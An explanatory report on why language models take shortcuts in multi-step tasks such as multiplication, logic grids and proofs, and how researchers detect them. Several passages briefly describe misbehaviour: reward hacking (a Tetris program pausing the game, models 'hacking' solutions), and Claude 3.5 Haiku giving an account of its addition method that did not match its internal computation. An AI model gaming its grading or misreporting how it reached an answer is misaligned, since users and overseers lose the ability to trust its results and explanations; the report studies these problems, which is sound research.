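# Why language models take shortcuts on structured reasoning tasks

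## What a shortcut is, and how researchers detect one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a way of reaching an answer that skips the computation a task's designers meant it to require, and that works only while some regularity in the data holds. For example, most photographs of cows have grass in them, so an image recognition network can label cows correctly by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under the term "shortcut learning". Language models also take shortcuts on problems whose structure a solver has to work out, such as finding a route on a map or chaining facts together.

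### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Its basic training is next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In this training, known as teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen different ones.

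A language model produces each token in one run of the network, called a forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send the text through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Latent reasoning is computation that a model does inside the network, without writing out intermediate steps. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify the number of layers as the main limit on latent reasoning.

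A chain of thought gets round this limit. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each written token becomes input to the next pass, so the text can serve as working memory. In 2022 researchers found that they could elicit such chains by adding worked examples, or just the words "think step by step", to the prompt. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain without such prompting. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) applies the term to models trained to produce long chains through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and to models trained to imitate them. The first was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) warns that the written steps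 may be justification after the fact rather than the steps that produced the answer.

### Depth, width and three numbers

Researchers describe how much computation a problem requires by drawing the procedure for solving it as a computation graph. The nodes are intermediate values, and arrows show which values each one comes from. For example, to work out 7 × 49 by hand, we multiply 7 × 9 to get 63, which gives a digit of 3 and a carry of 6. We multiply 7 × 4 to get 28, add the carry to get 34, and join 34 and 3 to get 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, which is four here (multiply, carry, add, join). In a chain of facts, each step is called a hop, meaning one inference or retrieval whose result the next step uses.

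Width is roughly the number of values a solver has to hold at once. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) formally defines both measures and computes width indirectly, from the most common distance between a node and its nearest input.

A three-number version of one of their tasks shows what it means to ignore a problem's structure. The task is to choose numbers from the list 4, 5, 4 with the largest possible sum, without choosing two neighbours. A greedy strategy takes the step that looks best now. It lacks lookahead, which means working out later steps before committing to an earlier one. Here it takes the 5, which rules out both 4s and leaves the total at 5. Comparing whole selections gives a better answer, 4 + 4 = 8.

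An exact method solves longer lists in one sweep. At each position, the solver keeps the larger of two totals: the best total so far without the new number, and the new number plus the best total from two places back. On 4, 5, 4, the running totals are 4, 5 and 8. Each total depends on the two before it, so the computation gets deeper as the list grows, but the solver never holds more than two earlier totals.

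The greedy rule is hard to detect because it usually gives the right answer. There are 125 lists of three whole numbers between 1 and 5. If ties go to an end number, greedy choice finds the best sum on 115 of them, or 92%, because it fails only when the middle number is the largest and still smaller than the sum of the two ends. A researcher who drew test lists at random from the 125 would see a high score and could easily conclude that the model compares selections. Testing the other ten lists would distinguish the two methods, because greedy choice gets all ten wrong.

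### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests on data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails an out-of-distribution test, one whose problems differ from the training problems in a controlled way, such as size. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to classify them by position. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller.

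Applying that definition requires a second set of data. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that applies to a single written solution. A solution takes a shortcut if its answer is correct but an essential step uses something that experts would not accept as exercising the ability under test. The same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. For example, trying out candidate roots of an equation is legitimate if the candidates cover every possibility, but recalling a likely answer and checking it against one condition is a shortcut if that check doesn't rule out the other answers.

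An exact, efficient method is not a shortcut in the sense used here, although *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for such methods. The paper studies state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation through a series of changes. Suppose someone flips a light switch many times. A solver can update "on" or "off" after every flip, or it can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd, which a transformer can do in a single layer. Counting works for every sequence, so it is not a shortcut in this report's sense. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained were less reliable than is mathematically possible. They did poorly on sequence lengths absent from training because what they had learned did depend on a regularity in the data.

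Shortcuts are sometimes hard to distinguish from legitimate methods. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues label this solution a hack, objecting that it replaces the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching set must be correct, and the same search would work on other problems of that form. The solution looks more like an efficient method that the problem's author had not wanted.

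A solver can also slip while using the right method, for example by comparing both selections from 4, 5, 4 but adding 4 + 4 to get 9. Dziri and colleagues call this a local error, and they call it a propagation error when a later step is sound but starts from a wrong value. Unlike these errors, what they call a restoration error, where a correct value follows from an incorrect computation, does suggest a shortcut, because something other than the written procedure, perhaps a memorised result, must have supplied the value.

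Reward hacking means exploiting how a task is graded. One program set to learn Tetris, for example, paused the game so that it could never lose. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a relative of shortcut learning, and the boundary between them is not sharp. Pausing Tetris exploits the scoring without playing the game, while the greedy rule still answers the question about the numbers and is right whenever the list happens to suit it. Most of what Ren and colleagues call "solution hacking", such as guessing a formula or extrapolating from a few cases, is shortcut-taking in this sense rather than reward hacking.

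### Ways of catching one

Scoring final answers cannot detect shortcuts, because a shortcut can still produce a correct answer. Ren and colleagues audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They judged that between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of the answers marked correct came from shortcuts. The share of all solutions that used a shortcut rose from 2.2% on easy textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

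They had three language models vote on whether each solution took a shortcut. Checked against human experts, the vote missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They call their figures lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, but about a third of the solutions in that sample were shortcuts. When a model rarely takes shortcuts, false alarms make up more of the errors, so the 8.2% figure could as easily be too high. Their other experiment is more convincing. They told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and refusals rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

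**Removing the cue.** Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a particular regularity can test this directly by building problems without it. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small early language model, on logic puzzles made of facts, if-then rules and a statement to prove. They generated some puzzles by writing the rules first and working out what was true, and others by fixing what was true first and writing rules to fit. When tested on puzzles generated the same way as its training puzzles, BERT scored above 95% at every reasoning depth. When trained on the truth-first puzzles and tested on the rules-first ones, it scored 53.0% at a depth of two steps, close to chance. The researchers also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every puzzle, which showed that the model had enough capacity for the task.

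One cue was the number of rules. More rules make more statements provable, and in the rules-first data "true" was the better guess above 40 rules. Zhang and colleagues could remove this cue by balancing the data, but they argue that countless subtler cues remain and that removing them all together would take too much computation. So if a model's score drops when a cue is removed, that is good evidence that the model used it, but a steady score rules out only that cue. Researchers can also test how well a crude program does when given only the cue. Geirhos and colleagues mention systems that answered questions about a film without access to the film. Where that is possible, a high score is little evidence of understanding films.

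The altered problems must still have a definite right answer, or the test will count answers as wrong when no right answer exists. For example, a network trained on photographs will certainly "fail" on white noise, which has no right answer.

A cue that works on small problems often fails on large ones, so many experiments on multiplication, puzzles and graphs increase the problem size step by step. But accuracy also falls when a model uses a correct method and makes occasional mistakes. A solver that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues prove more generally that the chance of a wrong final answer rises exponentially towards near-certainty as steps accumulate. Falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by itself. The particular wrong answers are more informative. For example, when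 the task is to find the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list, the correct answer for 4, 5, 4 is 8. A model that keeps answering 5 to lists like this is probably being greedy, taking the largest number first. Wrong sums with no pattern suggest occasional mistakes in a correct method.

Output limits cause false failures too. In the audit by Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned nothing on 22.7% of the problems because its reasoning ran extremely long. A grader who marks those blanks wrong is measuring whether the model can finish within the limit. Larger puzzles can also produce false successes. In the rules-first logic puzzles, a longer list of rules makes "true" a safer guess, so some larger puzzles are easier to get right by guessing.

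A procedure that follows a problem's structure should give the same answer when the premises are reordered or the objects renamed, so researchers can test for shortcuts by making these changes. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment on latent arithmetic in which models did well when the premises kept a fixed order and failed when the order was random. The models had been treating the operations as if their order made no difference, as though 5 − 3 equalled 3 − 5. Invented names test for reliance on memorised facts, because the training data cannot include facts about a word that did not exist. A model that passes such a test does not depend on that order or those names, but it could still be using a greedy strategy, which neither change would disrupt. A failure is ambiguous if the new wording is harder to process, for instance because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens,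 breaks a strange name into many pieces.

**Inspecting the network's internal states.** Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the network's internal activity. A probe may be able to read the intermediate result of a two-step problem even if the model doesn't use that result to compute its answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) deleted internal features from a model answering true-or-false questions. Deleting features that the probe relied on and that also strongly affected the model's output flipped up to 27% of its answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in a vision model that counts objects. Swapping some internal states changed the model's answer even though they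 carried only a faint trace of the count, while swapping others had no effect even though a probe could read the count from them accurately.

Swapping states in this way is called patching. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a problem, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Patching gives much stronger evidence than a probe, but it tests only the states the researcher chose to swap and can miss a computation spread across many places in the model.

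Researchers can test for a shortcut by deleting or editing steps in a model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same without a step, the model may not have used that step. Quanta Magazine's essay cites a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers. But an unchanged answer may also mean that the model noticed the damage and redid the work. When von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps, invented facts and random characters into the reasoning of nine open models, the models still reached the right answer in most cases, sometimes after writing far more than before.

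In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that an idea deleted from a model's chain of thought often reappears a few sentences later, and that handwritten insertions have small and unstable effects. They instead cut the chain at a given sentence, let the model write the rest many times, and compare the continuations that contain the idea with those in which it never appears. They mostly studied decisions, such as whether to blackmail someone, so it is less clear how well the method works on structured puzzles.

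Editing a written step can also overstate how much the model's answer depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups among invented names. When they changed a written step, the larger model's answer switched to the one implied by the change 88.2% of the time. When they left the text alone and patched the internal states behind the same step, it switched 76.9% of the time. For the smaller model, the switch rate under patching fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, so its written steps mattered least on the longest chains. Even a perfect version of this test would show only that the text contributes to the answer, not whether the model took a shortcut, because a model can write out a greedy strategy and follow it exactly, or compute an exact answer internally and write steps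 that play no part in it.

Patching requires access to a model's parameters, and editing a chain of thought requires the raw chain, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish for their reasoning models. Outside researchers therefore use both methods mostly on smaller open models, and those who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures found in these models may not occur in the newest commercial systems.

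## Multiplication, logic grids and number sequences

Dziri and colleagues asked in *Faith and Fate* whether language models that solve multi-step problems carry out the steps or match them against examples from their training. Between January and May 2023, they tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), GPT-3 and two open models, LLaMA and Flan-T5, on three tasks that a short program can solve exactly. These models are now out of date, but the paper's arguments still matter.

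The first task was multiplying two numbers of up to five digits each. The second was the logic grid, also known as a zebra puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in each house in a row and what else is true of them. One of the puzzles has three houses, numbered from the left. Arnold lives in the third, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis lover and the soccer lover live next to each other. Finding Eric's house requires all three clues. He can't live in the middle, because that would separate the tennis and soccer lovers, and Arnold lives in the third house, so Eric lives in the first. Larger grids need many such deductions. With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 216 for a three-by-three grid and about 10^17 for a six-by-six one.

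The third task, used in the 4, 5, 4 example, was to choose numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two that are next to each other. The lists held whole numbers from −5 to 5, and the model had to mark each number as chosen or not chosen.

ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems right and GPT-4 got 59%, with no worked examples in the prompt. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped little, and not at all on the logic grids. Examples with the steps written out, called scratchpads, raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew.

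### Training GPT-3 on the tasks

To test whether the models had just not seen enough multiplication, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on examples of each task. They used about 1.8 million multiplication problems, including nearly every problem up to three digits by three and four by two, along with about 142,000 number lists and 41,000 logic grids. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones.

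They then fine-tuned it on problems with every step written out, and the same thing happened. This result is more surprising, because a larger multiplication uses the same kinds of steps as a smaller one, only more of them.

The researchers tested two other explanations. Networks occasionally start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which is known as grokking, so the researchers kept training for 60 passes through the multiplication data, at a cost of $50,000, and spent another $40,000 on the version with written steps. Neither run helped with larger problems. They also suspected the tokeniser, so they trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million problems with one token per digit, but it still failed on three-digit by three-digit test problems. Training on every size was also impractical, since they estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 on all products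 up to five digits by five would cost $12 million without written steps and $700 million with them.

Because a collapse on larger problems is only weak evidence of a shortcut, Dziri and colleagues also looked at which problems GPT-3 got right.

For each intermediate value in a solution, the researchers counted how often the part of the computation graph leading up to it had occurred in training with the same numbers. In 47 × 83, for example, the step "7 × 3 = 21, write 1, carry 2" recurs in every problem whose numbers end in 7 and 3, but the hundreds digit depends on all four digits, so its full computation recurs far less often. In both multiplication and the number lists, these parts had appeared in training significantly more often for problems the model solved correctly than for problems it got wrong. The researchers conclude that transformers solve such tasks by "linearized subgraph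 matching", which means stringing together remembered pieces of computation instead of applying a general procedure.

This evidence is a correlation. Pieces of computation that involve few digits appear more often in training, but they are also easier to get right by any method. The researchers compared pieces of equal depth, which removes only some of that effect. Stronger evidence comes from four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training with written steps. On these problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised these products from its original training text.

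Memorisation seems to matter less in larger models. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, compared the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99 with frequency statistics from a large collection of web text. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. Sato reads this as a shift from memorising to calculating. But the largest model gets 98.6% of these products right, so it makes few errors that could correlate with frequency. The errors are better evidence of calculation. A 32-billion-parameter version answered 1006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. The last digit is correct and the total is off by exactly 20, which is consistent with a carrying error.

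### Which digits are easy to guess

Models often get part of a product right and the rest wrong. To predict which parts, Dziri and colleagues used a measure called relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is one digit of the answer and X is one or more digits of the question. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once X is known. The result is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

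Take 47 × 83 = 3901. The last digits give 7 × 3 = 21, so the answer must end in 1, whatever the other digits are. The leading digits, 4 and 8, give a rough size. Of the 100 products of a number in the forties and a number in the eighties, 78 start with 3 and the other 22 start with 4. But the hundreds digit of those products can be anything from 0 to 9, and finding it takes the whole calculation:

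- Units: 7 × 3 = 21. Write 1, carry 2.
- Tens: 4 × 3 + 7 × 8 + 2 = 70. Write 0, carry 7.
- Hundreds: 4 × 8 + 7 = 39. Write 9, carry 3.
- Thousands: write 3.

If the first carry is 1 instead of 2, the answer is 3891. Both middle digits are wrong, but the first and last are right and the total is off by only a quarter of a percent.

| Digit of 3901 | Most informative pair of input digits | Relative information gain, all two-digit products |
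|---|---|---|
| 3 | the leading digits, 4 and 8 | 0.79 |
| 9 | the leading digits, 4 and 8 | 0.10 |
| 0 | the last digits, 7 and 3 | 0.11 |
| 1 | the last digits, 7 and 3 | 1.00 |

Longer numbers make the middle digits of the product even harder to predict from any two input digits. When both numbers have at least three digits, no pair of input digits removes even 1% of the uncertainty about the middle digits. The models' errors fit this pattern, as GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 often got the outer digits, the order of magnitude and the number of trailing zeros right even when the full answer was wrong.

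Much newer models show similar errors when they answer without written steps. Sato told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the product, and it was right for every pair of numbers up to 126. Its first mistake was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10314 instead of 10414. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small open models on 16,991 products. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this odd-even pattern, and a smaller Qwen model showed a weaker version of it but was more accurate.

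A correct last digit is not evidence of a shortcut, because multiplying the last digits of two numbers always gives the last digit of their product and is also the first step of the schoolbook method. Relative information gain describes the task, not the model, so it doesn't determine what will be easy for a model. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which models got the first digit of products right but failed on the last, perhaps because they write numbers from left to right and have to produce the last digit after all the harder ones.

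In the number lists, the guessable parts are spread more evenly. Knowing a number's value removes roughly half of the uncertainty about whether to choose it, and also knowing its two neighbours' values brings the reduction to around 80% or more. A rule that uses only these three values will therefore get most choices right but still often produce a wrong list. If it were right 95% of the time, independently for each number, it would get a whole ten-number list right only about 60% of the time.

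### How errors accumulate

In the simplest version of the argument about accumulating errors, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, so its chance of completing L steps without an error is (1 − ε)^L. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes n² single-digit products, plus additions. With an error rate of 1% per product, the model would get all the products right 91% of the time for three-digit numbers, 78% for five-digit numbers and 10% for fifteen-digit numbers. With an error rate of 0.1%, the figures are 99%, 98% and 80%.

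The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every step regardless of the problem's length, and that a single error ruins the answer. Dziri and colleagues relax the last assumption in their theorem about repeated steps. They allow a wrong calculation to become correct again with probability at most c at each step, and prove that accuracy on very long problems is then at most c/(c + ε). They assume c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate number leads to a right one only by luck. If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, accuracy is at most about 9%.

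That assumption is the weak point, because a model that checks its work can recover on purpose. If it catches half of its mistakes at each step, c is 50% and the ceiling rises to 98%. The theorem still holds, but it no longer gives much reason to expect failure. It also doesn't rule out good performance on problems of a fixed size, because lowering ε tenfold makes problems about ten times as long feasible.

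The formula also doesn't fully explain the 2023 results. If GPT-4's 59% accuracy on three-digit products came from independent errors at a constant rate, it should have scored about 23% on five-digit products, which require 25 single-digit multiplications instead of nine. Its accuracy on the largest problems was near zero. Fine-tuned GPT-3 failed abruptly on problems just beyond its training sizes, whereas accumulating errors would have caused a gradual decline. Either the error rate per step rose with problem size, or the models were using a method other than working through the steps.

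### Why standard training misses the middle digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers with no written steps, giving the answer from the last digit to the first. One was a two-layer transformer trained on 80,800 problems. With standard training, on questions and answers alone, it got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A twelve-layer network did no better.

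Long multiplication is difficult because it has long-range dependencies, meaning that part of the output depends on inputs far away in the text. Each column has a running sum, which is the sum of the digit products that belong in that column plus the carry from the column to its right. For 47 × 83, the running sums are 21, 70, 39 and 3. The last digit of each sum goes in the answer, and the rest is the carry. In a four-digit by four-digit problem, the busiest column adds four products to a carry that depends on every column to its right.

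The network learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer almost immediately, and then the third from the end. It never learned the four in between. By then, nearly all of the training signal came from those four digits, but the errors on them stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small adjustment improves. This fits the information-gain figures, because if no one or two input digits help predict a middle digit, learning only part of the calculation barely reduces the error.

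They found two ways round this. The first, implicit chain of thought, trains the network on problems with written steps, then deletes some of the steps after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remain. This network reached 100% accuracy. In its first layer, the components that move information between positions each picked out a pair of digits and stored what was needed for their product. The second layer then collected the products needed for the current column. When the researchers changed a single digit in the question, the change affected the middle of the answer, as it should. This did not happen in the network with standard training.

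The second fix added a training objective that rewarded the network for predicting the running sum at each column. The network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. The successful networks had the same two-layer architecture as the failing one, plus a training signal that rewarded partial progress. This conflicts with the University of Chicago's summary of the work, which describes the failing network as lacking an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results.

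The second fix works only if someone knows the algorithm and can supply the running sums. Bai and colleagues also did not test numbers longer than four digits, so the 100% result applies to only one size. Standard training does not always fail this badly, since they cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model reached 95%.

Long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits and a carry, so Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency is a "mirage" created by writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of layers. Wei laid out the products of all pairs of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid and trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network (321 parameters) that repeatedly updates each cell from the cells around it. After training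 on numbers of two to six bits, it got every test problem right at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits.

The result is impressive, but it depended heavily on the setup. The grid already contained all the digit products, arranged so that the network only had to shift them into the right column and add them. The training data also showed the correct next state of the grid at every step, so the network learned one local update and did not have to discover the method. The layout was not enough by itself, because transformers given the same grid and training learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei tested only binary multiplication, where carrying is simpler than in decimal.

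The two papers disagree less than Wei suggests. The first digit of a product still depends on distant inputs, and in Wei's system information from those inputs moves one cell at a time over thousands of updates. A transformer that answers directly has only a few layers to gather the same information. Together, the papers suggest that multiplication is hard to learn when a model must answer directly, and much easier as a long series of small steps if training shows those steps.

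### How Claude added 36 and 59

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, added 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others calculated the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

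Looking up a rough total is a good way to add if something else supplies the last digit. The sum must end in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, and the only number ending in 5 that is close to 96 is 95. This method is not a shortcut in this report's sense as long as the rough total is always close enough. The mismatch between the model's method and its explanation matters more, because anyone who relied on the explanation would have thought that the model used the schoolbook procedure. But the model gave its explanation afterwards, when asked, so this case is only weak evidence about whether the steps a model writes before answering are the ones it uses.

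The evidence comes from circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace parts of the model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate those parts, then trace how features in the replacement influence one another. The resulting diagram describes an approximation of the model, so it can leave out computation that the replacement fails to capture.

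### How newer models do

Language models now multiply much more accurately when they write out the steps. In tests reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.2% with minimal reasoning to 97.8% with maximal reasoning. DeepSeek v3.1's accuracy rose from 20.2% to 63.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 20.6% to only 42.2%.

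The size of the numbers that models can multiply has also grown quickly. In late 2024, AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* reported that GPT-4o had trouble with four-digit numbers and the reasoning model o1 with numbers of more than nine digits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight digits and all failed at fifteen. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025. The test uses very few problems, and one with such a memorable pattern may well appear in training data, so random nine-digit numbers would be a better check.

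The remaining errors often look like slips in a real procedure. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B correctly computed the partial products of 62 × 79 as 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), which tested models on adding increasingly long numbers, carrying mistakes and misaligned digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. As the numbers got longer, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum.

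Code also helps with other deep calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports on circuit problems of increasing depth. Without tools, OpenAI's Sol solved all ten problems at a depth of 15 but only one of 100 at a depth of 255. When it could run code, it solved 44 of 50 at a depth of 255.

The 2026 evidence on logic grids in this section comes from small open models. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3 on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 grids with up to six houses and six attributes. A four-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions solved 98% of the grids with fewer than 1,000 possible arrangements, 48% of those with between a million and ten billion, and 6% of the largest.

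This drop with size resembles the decline from 2023, but it may have as much to do with the researchers' limit of 4,096 tokens per output as with the models' reasoning. The version of the same model trained to reason at length did far worse, solving 79% of the smallest grids and none in the two largest groups. Long reasoning should help on these puzzles, so that version probably ran out of tokens.

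Skaisgiris and colleagues also had the models translate the clues into a formal description and pass it to an exact solver. This raised the overall score of the basic four-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 52.7% to 84.9%, and its score on the largest grids from zero to 51.5%. The instruction-following version's overall score barely changed, because gains on the large grids cancelled out losses on the small ones. The solver makes no search errors, but the translation can be wrong. If the translated clues have no solution, or more than one, the system prompts the model to try again. If a mistranslated puzzle has exactly one solution, the system accepts it and returns the wrong answer.

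## Proofs and word problems: taking the nearest available step

Unlike long multiplication, which fixes every step, a proof may allow several valid deductions at once, only some of which lead to the conclusion. The description of language models as "greedy" in choosing among them comes from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), which found that the best model tested nearly always made valid deductions but often picked the wrong one.

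### Checking every step of a proof

Saparov and He wrote a program that generates small fictional worlds. Each world is a chain of three to ten invented kinds of thing, with properties attached, which the program turns into plain sentences. The model has to write out its reasoning and then say whether a statement about one individual is true. Here is a short puzzle of the same type:

> Every lorp is a brimble. Every brimble is a tosk. Every tosk is a fenn. Brimbles are not blue. Every quill is blue. Max is a lorp. True or false: Max is blue.

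The proof takes two steps. Max is a lorp, so Max is a brimble, so Max is not blue, and the answer is "false". But once a solver knows that Max is a brimble, it can also validly deduce that Max is a tosk. That branch leads to "Max is a fenn", from which nothing more can be deduced, and the solver still can't tell whether Max is blue.

The sentence about quills prevents a shortcut. Without it, "blue" would appear in only one fact, "Brimbles are not blue", and a model could answer from the word "not" instead of following the chain. When Saparov and He left such sentences out, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback, got almost every answer right.

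Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, a second program could translate each line of the model's reasoning back into formal logic. It checked whether the line followed from the facts and earlier lines, whether it skipped any deductions, and whether it was useful. Saparov and He call a step misleading if it starts from premises in the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it, as "Max is a tosk" does. A proof with misleading steps could still count as correct if the model eventually reached the goal.

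The models received eight worked examples and then puzzles of one, three or five hops, with 400 puzzles for each combination of settings. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. On the five-hop puzzles about fictional worlds, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. Yet in the hardest version, which listed the facts in the opposite order to the one the proof needed, only about 55% of its proofs were correct. In its failed proofs, the first departure from the correct route was far more often a misleading step than an invalid one. The first error in smaller models' proofs was more often an invalid deduction or a skipped step.

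In one failure, InstructGPT had to work out whether Alex was hot. It correctly derived that Alex was a dumpus, and it was given the fact that dumpuses are not hot. Instead of using that fact, it continued up the chain to vumpuses and numpuses, ran out of facts, and invented the claim that numpuses are jompuses. This led back to its starting point, where it concluded that Alex was feisty and answered "true".

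Sampling more proofs barely helped. When Saparov and He sampled 40 proofs per puzzle and kept the most probable one, 56% were correct, up from 54.5%. Giving the model worked examples of a search backtracking from dead ends produced 55%. In the failures they inspected, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so the errors were not due to unlucky sampling.

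"Greedy" is a slightly generous description of these mistakes, because a simple greedy strategy solves every one of these puzzles by using any available fact that settles the question and otherwise moving up to the next kind. InstructGPT often failed even to compare the available steps with the goal, which is much easier than looking several steps ahead. The experiment is good evidence that the model chose badly between valid steps, but it provides little evidence about longer lookahead.

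The model did much better when the facts in the puzzle matched reality, such as cats being carnivores, and it then did no worse on five-hop problems than on three-hop ones. It seems to have skipped some of the deductions by using links it had already learned, a shortcut that works only when the puzzle's facts are true.

### Facts in an unhelpful order

InstructGPT did worse on long proofs when the facts were listed in the reverse of the order the proof used them. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect directly. On proofs that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo was right 96.5% of the time when the rules appeared in the order of use, and between 76% and 84.5% of the time in other orders. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30% to 2% or less. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, so the nearest step was the next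 one in the text. When that rule did not apply yet, they often invented the missing fact.

Models behave the same way on word problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of his remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The problem then adds that he lost ten bills on the way home. He therefore had 40 bills when he got home and 20 after spending half, worth $400, which tripled to $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. A model that followed the order of the text halved 50 bills instead of 40, subtracted the lost ten at the end and answered 290.

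On 220 reordered problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. The drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary reordering, because Chen and colleagues searched for orders that made a model fail.

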